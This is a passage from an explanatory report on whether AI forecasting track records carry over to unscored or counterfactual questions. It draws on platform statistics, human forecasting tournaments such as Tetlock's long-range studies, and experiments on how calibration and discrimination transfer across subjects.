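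*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) found this effect in real data. Of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 had a scheduled date that was still in the future. Including those 35 made events appear to happen 1.47 percentage points more often for a given forecast. The remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date has not passed, even if the answer is already known, as Metaculus does in its public track record. Only events without a fixed date can cause the problem. Metaculus's data do not mark these events, so *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) relied on sorting the questions by hand.

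A question can be scored only if someone can find out what happened. Bosse and colleagues had the most trouble with outcomes buried in databases and with obscure events that didn't occur. Everyone would hear about it if the United States attacked Greenland, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it hasn't. A lack of reports is only weak evidence that neither the EU nor Italy has published a tender for extending a particular cable project to East Africa. Forecasting records therefore over-represent events that are conspicuous or that an official source reports on schedule.

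Finally, the platform may annul the question. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. To estimate the rate for their own system, Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 of its questions by hand. The expert judged that three needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named source did not publish the required figures. They estimate a rate of 3.9%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus.

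The system also settles its own questions, and gets about 95% of them right. In the expert's sample, it answered two questions wrongly and answered two more that it should have annulled. Two wrong answers in every hundred can worsen a forecaster's Brier score by up to 0.02, and the effect is largest when the forecaster was confident and correct.

Published comparisons usually omit annulled questions, as Metaculus's comparison of bots with its Pros did. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public collection of expert, crowd and AI forecasts, shows annulled questions beside the resolved ones, so readers can see which questions the scores leave out.

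### What the missing scores could be

Suppose a share *r* of all the questions gets scored, with an average Brier score of *B*. If *U* is the average score that the forecaster would have received on the rest, the average over all the questions is

*rB* + (1 − *r*)*U*.

Nobody knows *U*, but a Brier score must lie between 0 and 1. If 60% of the questions have scores and these average 0.10, the overall average is at least 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 and at most 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46. A score of 0.06 would be excellent, while 0.46 is far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Scoring more questions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of *B* but would not narrow this range.

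The width depends only on the share of questions that are missing. If annulment removed 8% and nothing else was missing, the same score of 0.10 would put the overall average between 0.09 and 0.17, which is tolerable. The earlier filters matter much more. The best AI that Bosse and colleagues tested scored 0.134 on their 1,499 questions. If we treat all 14,073 original questions as the ones of interest, its average over them could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.91. (Some of the discarded questions were duplicates, so this overstates the problem a little.)

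These limits are so wide because they rest on no assumptions about the missing questions. An overconfident forecaster can easily do worse on them than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.25. One who says 90% about things that turn out to be true half the time scores 0.41. So even for a good forecaster, it isn't safe to assume that *U* is at most 0.25, which would shrink the range in the first example to between 0.06 and 0.16.

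For this decision, the funder needs to know, rather than the overall average, the AI's accuracy on questions like the one about the cancelled programme, which is part of *U*. The score *B* is evidence about that accuracy only if there is some reason to think that the scored and unscored questions are alike.

### Reweighting the record

If the scored questions differ from the unscored ones in known ways, we can sometimes correct for it. Suppose 80% of an AI's scored questions were about the next month, with an average Brier score of 0.08, and 20% were about the next year, with an average of 0.20. Its overall score is 0.104. Someone whose own questions are 30% about the next month and 70% about the next year should expect 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.164 instead. This amounts to giving each scored question a weight of

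share of that kind among the asker's questions ÷ share of that kind among the scored questions.

The year-ahead questions get a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 and the month-ahead questions get 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375.

Reweighting can correct an unrepresentative mix of subjects, horizons or question types. Murphy's results show that the mix matters even among resolved questions. On the index where always answering 50% earns 50, his system scored about 72 on the two sets of ForecastBench questions he had chosen, but about 69 across all 23,150 resolved entries it could have forecast. The market questions in his two sets were 6.5 points easier than those in the full collection, and the database questions were 1.2 points harder.

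The correction assumes that, within each kind of question, the AI would do as well on the unscored ones as on the scored ones. That may be wrong, because year-ahead questions that someone could word precisely are probably easier than those that no one could.

Reweighting also needs enough scored questions of the right kind. Suppose 70% of what the asker wants to know resembles only four questions in a record of 400. Each of the four then makes up 17.5% of the reweighted average, which is about as uncertain as an average of eight equally weighted questions. If no scored question resembles the target, the formula divides by zero, and no choice of weights can supply the missing information.

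Describing the questions too broadly can hide this failure. The AI's record might include 30 questions on research funding, such as whether an agency would renew a grant by March. They share a subject with the question about the cancelled programme, so a computer would match them. But they are about what an agency will do, while the funder wants to know what a programme would have achieved.

Bosse and colleagues suggest adding conditional questions, such as whether some outcome will occur if a government enacts a policy. These would resemble the funder's question more closely. But only questions whose condition came true would get a score, and governments don't enact policies at random.

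### Rare disasters

In Sempere's example of a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, described earlier, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. After ten years without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 0% every year has a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who correctly said 2% has a score of 0.0004. So the forecaster who ignored the danger has about an 82% chance of having the better record after ten years.

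In the other 18% of cases, the forecaster who said 2% is ahead. With one catastrophe in the decade, the average scores are 0.0964 for saying 2% and 0.1 for saying 0%. Compared with saying 0%, saying 2% adds 0.0004 points to the total in each quiet year and removes 0.0396 in a year with a catastrophe, so one catastrophe makes up for 99 quiet years. The correct forecast wins on average, but a catastrophe becomes more likely than not only after 35 years, and FutureEval's comparisons of bots with professionals began in 2024.

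If a catastrophe such as human extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, the forecaster who gave it a 0% chance will have the best score in every record that anyone reads. An organisation that chose an AI by its score would therefore tend to pick one that underestimates such risks. Questions that resolve early have the opposite effect of making correct forecasts look too low, so no standard correction works for every record.

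### How accuracy varies by subject

Li and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the subject. They tested AI models without access to search. For two 2025 models from Anthropic, the Brier scores on questions that closed after mid-2025 were as follows (lower is better):

| Subject | Questions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
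| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Sport | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 |

Across all subjects, the two models' scores differed by only 0.009. But geopolitics was the older model's best subject and the newer model's worst. With 34 questions, luck could explain much of that contrast. Either way, someone with a geopolitical question can't assume that one version's record on geopolitics applies to the next.

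Karkar and Chopra also found large differences between subjects. GPT-5, answering without search, scored 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sport, with 25 questions in each. When they gave it news articles, its score improved to 0.23 on sport but worsened from 0.24 to 0.27 on entertainment. In one case, an AI that had correctly rejected a prediction about tariffs reversed its answer after being given headlines that called the increase likely. For the newer models in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), the average forecasting error was 0.054 on climate and 0.081 on commodities, and all four models did better on climate.

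Grouping questions by subject can hide the reason for a good score. Murphy's system scored 83.0 on ForecastBench's Wikipedia questions and 49.6 on its share price questions, where always answering 50% would score about the same. Share prices are close to unpredictable over the periods the questions cover. Half of the 40 Wikipedia questions asked whether a vaccine for some disease would exist within the next few months, and the answer was always No. A high score on those questions is no reason to trust the system's view of which vaccines will exist in 2040, even though both concern vaccines.

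Murphy also measured how much of the variation in scores came from the questions and how much from the forecasting method. He compared 12 versions of his system on 400 questions, with five attempts at each. The question accounted for 62% of the variation and the version for 2.7%. Most of the rest came from chance or from some versions doing better on particular questions. The versions had much in common, so a wider range of forecasters would differ more.

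### Question type and horizon

AI systems caught up with people sooner on some types of question than on others. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's database questions in May 2026, before matching them on its market questions. The institute suggests that AI has an advantage when forecasting consists of looking up data and establishing base rates. Yet a simple method sometimes does better than AI even on questions of this kind. On questions about French temperatures, a count of past temperatures at the same time of year scored 59.1 points, while Cassi's system scored 51.0.

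The spring 2026 comparison of bots and Pros by question type, described earlier, used 63 yes/no questions, 21 numeric questions and only nine multiple-choice questions. A year earlier, the bots trailed the Pros on all three types, by 15 to 33 points.

The time left before a question closes also matters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that AI forecasts generally become more accurate as the outcome approaches, because more information is available. Some AI models beat the market price earlier on, but the market responded faster to late news and was more accurate near the end. The *Hindcast* benchmark (2026) sets the forecast date at the day before each market closes, so its scores are hard to compare with scores for forecasts made three months ahead, even on the same questions.

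An AI that forecasts better than another over short horizons could forecast worse over long ones. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) asked 28 models to forecast quantities such as population and territory in a simulated world. At the shortest horizon, more capable models made better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the longest, the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse. The 95% interval for the long-horizon correlation, −0.72 to −0.02, barely excludes zero, and a simulation may not behave like the real world. Still, the result is a reason not to apply a short-term ranking of AI systems to long-term questions without further evidence.

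One possible reason is that habits that help with short-term questions can hurt on long-term ones. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No. A forecaster rewarded on such questions learns to expect delay. But over ten years many of those plans will go ahead, and Sempere warns that "things will change more slowly than you think" may be a bad rule for long-term forecasts.

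Almost everything known about the accuracy of AI forecasts comes from questions that closed within months. Good Judgment makes this objection to Metaculus's contests, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether calibration on short-term, well-specified questions extends to long-term, vague ones. The next section describes some results for human forecasts over decades.

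### A checklist

The table compares the funder's question with a typical record of AI forecasts.

| What to compare | What to find out about the record | The cancelled programme |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Did the questions come from news, markets or people with decisions to make? | One funder's decision, which no platform asked about |
| Wording | How strict were the rules for accepting a question? | Too vague until the funder defines "succeeded" |
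| Horizon | Which horizons have produced scores? | Several years of research, against a record of weeks or months |
| Outcome | Could someone look up what happened? | No, and nobody ever will |
| Reasoning | Did the questions ask what will happen or what a change would cause? | What would have happened without the cancellation |
| Subject | How many questions were on this subject, and did this version of the AI answer them? | Probably a few on research funding |
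| Rarity | Did the event in question ever happen in the record? | Depends on how often such programmes succeed |
| Missing questions | How many did the platform annul, drop or leave open? | The developer may have to supply this |

Some mismatches matter more than others. If the record has a few dozen questions on the right subject but too many on other subjects, reweighting can correct the imbalance. Rewriting can fix a vague question, as long as the new version still covers what the funder wants to know. But if all the scored questions are about what will happen and the target is about what would have happened, reweighting can't help, because the record has no questions of the target's type.

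The closest scored questions here would be forecasts of whether similar programmes met their goals. The funder should choose these before looking at the AI's scores, because it is easy to find a resemblance in questions the AI got right. All of them would still be about programmes that ran to the end. If funders tend to cancel the weaker ones, an AI that is well calibrated on completed programmes could be too optimistic about cancelled ones, and the funder couldn't detect this from its record. Whether to trust the AI then depends on how well forecasting skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of question, and most of the long-term evidence on that comes from human forecasters.

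## Whether forecasting skill carries over in people

People have kept scored forecasting records for decades, and many of them have also given views on questions that nobody can score yet. Their records are the best place to look for evidence of whether skill on scored questions carries over to other questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts how likely various disasters were, including human extinction. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, working through four stages of deliberation over four months. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped other participants forecast better. (It scored the most distant questions by agreement with other forecasters, a method covered in a later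 section.) The same people also answered questions about the next few years, so the institute could later check whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about extinction.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

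| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and experts instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

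Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

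The institute then compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a correlation near zero can show

The superforecasters gave much lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the experts did. In the tournament, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, and the more accurate participants did not lean towards high or low estimates of that risk. These results undermine the argument that the lower estimates deserve more trust because superforecasters are better at forecasting.

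The result doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. The institute could only compare forecasters' accuracy with their beliefs about extinction, and nobody knows which of those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%. The most accurate forecasters all say about 5%, while half of the least accurate say 1% and the other half say 9%. Skill has carried over completely, but both groups average 5%, so the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is zero. It would help to know whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more than inaccurate ones, although people can also agree because they share a mistake.

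Luck also hides real correlations. If a share *R* of the variation in people's accuracy scores comes from real differences in skill, and the rest is luck, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √*R*.

With 169 people, a measured correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. If *R* is 0.25, a plausible guess for 38 questions, then the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3 when the measured one is zero.

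The participants were also too similar in skill to provide a strong test. The institute had picked all of them for their records or their knowledge, and the public scored much lower, so the range of skill is much wider outside the tournament. People who forecast as badly as the public sample may also have less well-founded views about extinction, but a comparison among 169 capable people wouldn't reveal that.

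Finally, a total score mixes different kinds of error. Someone who expected too little from AI could get the same total as someone who expected too much from hydrogen, although only the first mistake seems relevant to extinction from AI. Scoring the AI questions separately would avoid this, but would leave very few outcomes. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also notes that participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its risks. People who made nearly the same short-run forecasts will get nearly the same scores, however much they disagree about extinction.

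Questions on which the groups disagree are more informative. One such question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

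### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied longer-range forecasts whose outcomes are now known. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* used about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. The findings in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) include overconfidence and the difficulty of beating even simple statistical models.

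In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject two claims that people often cite the book to prove: that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Experts did beat chance, but they struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. Their accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, but the book had no data on whether forecasts beyond five years were futile.

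The 2023 paper scores long-range forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. In 1988 he asked 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons, which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 more, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes, and added questions about which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts could not be scored until 2022. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

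| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base rates come from what actually happened, which no forecaster could have known, so beating them is a real achievement.

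Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) measured discrimination separately in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators. Discrimination here is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability of going nuclear to a country that did than to one that didn't. For 25-year forecasts, it was about 97% for specialists and 89% for other forecasters. At five years the figures were 98% and 93%. So the specialists, who were better at short range, were still better at long range, and by a wider margin. This is probably the clearest evidence that forecasting skill can last over decades.

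It comes from very few events, though. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, and no other country on the list went nuclear. Specialists gave these three average probabilities of 71% to 75% over 25 years, while the other forecasters gave 51% to 54%. Judging from the averages and spreads in the paper, about half of the specialists' advantage at 25 years comes from these three countries. The paper's significance test uses 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but many involve the same countries, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests.

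Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they chose subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. But participants had only about a minute per country, and might have done better with more time.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred by 2022, so the specialists have better scores. But for 100 years the specialists gave 40% and the others 42%, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't narrow down the long-run risk. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73.

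The study offers a little evidence on whether accurate forecasters are also more logical. A constant risk of 10% every five years compounds to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years mostly raised their later estimates by less than this formula requires. Tetlock and colleagues say the nuclear specialists came closest to it, but in their regression, expertise made no significant difference to how far people departed from the formula (p = 0.31).

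### Superforecasters or subject experts?

Both sides of the dispute over whom to trust about the distant future can use these results.

The best argument for subject experts is that a long-run forecast depends mostly on what the forecaster thinks the event resembles. Someone who regards advanced AI as one more new technology will start from a very low risk of extinction, since no technology has caused it, while someone who thinks it is more like the arrival of a more capable species will start much higher. Years of accurately forecasting elections and oil prices give little practice in choosing between such comparisons. Subject experts may choose better, and the specialists' success with questions about nuclear weapons suggests that their knowledge can improve forecasts that span decades.

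The AI results in the 2022 tournament also favour the experts. On the four tests, the probability they gave to what happened was 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But all four outcomes reflect the same faster-than-expected progress in AI. If we treat them as a single observation, the typical ratio is about 2.8 to 1, and the truth is probably nearer that figure. These results are evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress, and an expert could be right about that and still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

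The best argument for trusting superforecasters over experts is that nobody is an expert on the whole question. Whether AI causes extinction depends on regulation, economics and military decisions as well as on the technology, and an AI researcher is an amateur on most of these. People who study a danger may also have chosen to do so because they already thought it was large. In the tournament, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This looks more like a general tendency to expect progress than superior knowledge.

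Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than other forecasters did. The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study, which is a common complaint about experts. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

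Treisman, one of the commentators, proposes that expertise helped with nuclear weapons and not with borders because it helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs particular technology and strong motives to build a bomb, whereas borders can change in many ways. By this account, expertise should be more useful for predicting AI's technical progress than for predicting how governments and companies will respond to it. Extinction depends on both, so it makes sense to consult both groups, especially since combining forecasts helped in the tournament and in Tetlock's data.

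*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* is more sceptical, and argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions. The nuclear results show that this isn't true of every long-range forecast. The claim is hard to refute for forecasts of extinction, because no one has a record of getting such questions right.

### Counterfactual questions in simulated worlds

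None of this evidence tests judgments about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but the funder needs such a judgment about its cancelled research programme. US intelligence agencies routinely draw lessons from judgments of this kind. Yet almost no research had measured their accuracy, according to *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, by the agencies' research branch, IARPA. IARPA's FOCUS programme tried to fill this gap using computer simulations, in which researchers can change one thing and rerun the simulated history. Hundreds of people took part, according to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*.

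Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which four teams competed. The control group was a team of students training to be intelligence analysts. Two research companies, Raytheon BBN and Charles River Analytics, each ran a team. The fourth team was made up of 30 superforecasters, who over a year answered 100 questions about four simulations, including an epidemic and the strategy game *Civilization V*.

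In one game, the Incas, played by the computer, had become dominant by turn 500. The forecasters had to say what would have happened if the river around the Incas' capital had been dry from the start. They had a 57-page report on the game and the results of 50 other games they had been allowed to run. One superforecaster, Ezra Karger, began by counting how often civilisations in those games reached various sizes, which gave him 300 cases because each game had six players. Another, Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist who had never played *Civilization*, first condensed the report into about 200 words. The researchers could then rerun the game many times with a dry river and compare the results with the forecasts.

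Quartz reports that the superforecasters did well. War on the Rocks' *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, which Tetlock co-wrote, adds that research in simulated worlds has reinforced the finding that top forecasters are well calibrated, but gives no figures. Tetlock worked on FOCUS, so he is well informed but not a neutral judge. Calibration is also easier to achieve when forecasters can count outcomes in 50 other games, whereas the funder has no reruns in which the programme continued.

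A smaller study connected with FOCUS bears more directly on whether a factual record helps. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, put people in teams of three and trained them on one of five simulations. Each team spent 12 hours over six days on 18 what-if questions. The researchers then tried several ways of combining the members' answers. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about factual outcomes increased the team's error slightly, by 0.0019. Including each person's earlier estimates along with the final ones reduced it by 0.0066, more than any other method they tried.

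This is weak evidence against using a factual record to choose whom to believe on a counterfactual. The differences are small, and there isn't much to gain from reweighting a team of three. Participants also had background material on what had happened in the simulation, so factual accuracy may have reflected careful reading more than forecasting skill.

Real history can't be rerun, so the War on the Rocks article instead examines how much a change in the past would alter what analysts believe now. The researchers estimated that the analysts most worried about China would put the chance of it lashing out militarily within ten years at 39%, and that this would fall only to 32% if Taiwan had prepared its defences better. This comparison can show which disagreements about the past affect people's forecasts, but the analysts could still be wrong about what would have happened.

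### How AI systems differ from people

The human evidence is weak in large part because people can answer few questions and the outcomes take a long time to arrive. Tetlock's participants spent an hour or two on their forecasts, and he then had to wait 25 years. An AI can answer thousands of questions in a day. Researchers can also give an extra fact to one copy of it and not to another, which is impossible with a person who has already thought about the question.

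*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a benchmark built on Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series. It can produce questions over any time horizon, examples of rare events, and pairs of worlds that differ in a single intervention. Karger, who once answered such questions as a superforecaster, can now put more of them to AI systems than any human team could manage.

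Asking each AI model more questions reduces the role of luck in its score, but the measured correlation between skill on two kinds of question is still imprecise when there are few models. With 20 models, its margin of error is about 0.44, however many questions each one answers. Many models also share training data and methods, so 20 models provide less evidence than 20 unrelated forecasters would. AI models do vary much more in skill than the tournament's participants did, which makes a correlation easier to detect. But the better forecasters among them tend to be the generally more capable models, so it can be hard to tell whether a model's forecasting record adds anything to what we already knew about it.

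In other respects, an AI's record may deserve less trust than a person's. The best human forecasters in Tetlock's later tournaments tended to be open-minded, to be good with numbers, and to break big questions into smaller ones, all of which help with many kinds of question. A developer can train an AI directly on resolved questions, and its score may improve because it has learned what such questions have in common, without its judgment improving more broadly. People and AI systems may also have different reasons to answer carefully when they won't be scored, which a later section examines.

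Human forecasters also change more slowly than AI models. The specialists who judged nuclear risks well in 1997 probably kept much of what they knew for years. But a developer may replace an AI model within months, before even its one-year forecasts have resolved.

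## Whether forecasting skill carries over in AI systems

Researchers can't teach people to judge drug experiments, keep them ignorant of genetics, and then test them on genetics. With an AI model, they only have to choose the training data. Several recent studies train or correct a model on one kind of question and test it on another, which tests transfer more directly than comparing people's scores does. All of them use questions with answers that someone can check, so none covers a case like the funder's cancelled research programme. (A later section describes Ryan Greenblatt's proposal to chart how an AI's performance changes as answers get harder to check.)

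### Leaving out one subject

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) turned published biology data into 96,000 questions. Each question contains a hypothesis, for example that a specific drug raises the activity of a specific gene in one line of cancer cells. The model is given the results of up to 16 other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. A real experiment has already tested the hypothesis directly, but the model isn't given its result. The questions cover the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and the links between genetic variants and human traits.

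Two leading models without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had Brier scores of 0.288 and 0.277, both worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Yet when one hypothesis was true and another false, they gave the true one a higher probability about three quarters of the time. They scored badly mostly because their probabilities were consistently too low.

The team then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, on the outcomes. It scored 0.177 after training on all three subjects. To test transfer, the team also trained three versions on two subjects each and tested each on the subject left out. The first three columns of figures are Brier scores, and the last three show how much of the improvement from full training each version kept.

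| Subject left out | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Brier gain kept | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 70% | 86% | 10% |
| Genes cancer cells depend on | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 46% | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 26% | 58% | −7% |

The model kept 70% of the gain, but it started from such a poor score that it still did no better than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. The only subject on which a model beat 0.25 without having trained on it was the genes that cancer cells depend on.

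The last two columns come from a standard way of splitting the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + *b*(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the base rate. To calculate the parts, sort the forecasts into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The calibration error is the average squared gap between a band's mean forecast and the share of its hypotheses that were true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate. For Boris, the well-calibrated forecaster in the first section, the sum is 0 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.12. (It is exact only if all the forecasts within a band are equal.)

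Most of the calibration gain carried over to the new subject, but almost none of the discrimination gain did. Training on the other subjects taught the models roughly how high their probabilities should be, without teaching them which hypotheses should get the high ones. On two of the subjects, the models told true hypotheses from false ones about as well as they had before training, and on genetic variants they did somewhat worse.

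Even calibration might not carry over so well elsewhere. Igoe and colleagues chose the questions so that half the hypotheses were true in every subject, and they acknowledge that this may explain the result. A model whose probabilities are too low can learn to move them towards 50%, which improves its calibration wherever half the hypotheses are true. In the original data, cancer cells depend on a given gene only about 10% of the time. On questions with that base rate, always answering 50% would still get a Brier score of 0.25, while always answering 10% would get a better score of 0.09.

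The failure of discrimination also has a partial explanation. On genetic variants, the fully trained model gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before reading any evidence, so it had learned facts about the subject that training on drugs couldn't supply. But on the genes that cancer cells depend on, it started near 50% and improved by reading the evidence. Using evidence this way looks like a more general skill, but it didn't carry over either.

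### Why the split matters for a single answer

Calibration is most useful to someone who has many answers, such as a laboratory that plans its budget around how many of its 1,000 hypotheses will turn out to be true. Someone with one question wants to know about that particular case, but a calibrated AI that can't discriminate gives only the base rate, as Anna did in the first section.

The difference can be large. In the biology results on genetic variants, the discrimination figure was 0.105 for the fully trained model and 0.005 for the one that had not trained on that subject. If both models were perfectly calibrated, their probabilities would typically differ from 50% by the square roots of these figures, or about 32 percentage points for the first model and 7 for the second.

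Suppose that 40% of programmes like the funder's meet their goals, and the AI gives the cancelled one a 75% chance. The 35-point difference supposedly reflects information specific to this programme. If calibration is the only skill that has carried over, the funder should move its estimate most of the way back to 40%. The funder also has to supply the 40%, since calibration learned elsewhere doesn't include the base rate for cancelled programmes.

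### Corrections learned on other questions

Poor calibration is easy to repair when outcomes from the same subject are available. Igoe and colleagues used half of the biology questions to recalibrate GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then scored them on the other half. The models' Brier scores fell to 0.206 and 0.200 respectively. Questions that never resolve have no such outcomes, so any correction has to come from other questions.

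In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer questions from four benchmarks, and then asked it whether each answer was right. They took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence, and tried several corrections to improve these figures. The simplest replaces each level of confidence with the share of answers at that level that were right.

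Another correction uses the model's written reasoning. A second AI answers ten yes/no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, takes two answers seriously or checks a key step. The method then corrects the confidence separately for answers with and without each feature. This can reveal errors that cancel out in an average. In one group of computer security questions, answers with a confidence of 70–80% were right 75% of the time, which looks well calibrated. But when the reasoning treated several answers as plausible, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest.

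The table gives Brier scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, for corrections learned on each benchmark.

| Correction learned on | Simple correction | Reasoning-based correction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| MMLU itself | 0.137 | 0.113 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.195 | 0.128 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 0.439 | 0.240 |

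The simple correction learned on PopQA nearly doubled the Brier score when applied to MMLU. The model had answered only 21% of the PopQA questions correctly, so the correction lowered its confidence, but it answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly. Of the twelve ways to learn a correction on one benchmark and apply it to another, the simple correction made scores worse in five, all involving PopQA. The reasoning-based correction made them worse in only one, and only slightly.

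A likely explanation is that visible doubt in the reasoning means much the same thing in chemistry as in trivia, even when the share of correct answers is completely different. If so, the AI's reasoning about an unscored question may be a better guide to the accuracy of its answer than an average error rate from other questions. But Fedorova and colleagues studied one small model on questions with known answers. Careful reasoning about a cancelled programme will nearly always mention several plausible outcomes, so mentioning them may no longer separate good answers from bad ones. The written reasoning also may not match how the model reached its answer, although the correction works as long as the two are statistically related.

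### Training on forecasts

The biology model was trained on experiments, and the reliability predictors on exams and trivia. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to forecast world events, using about 52,000 questions that software had written from news articles. A typical question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model must name someone and give the probability that the answer is right.

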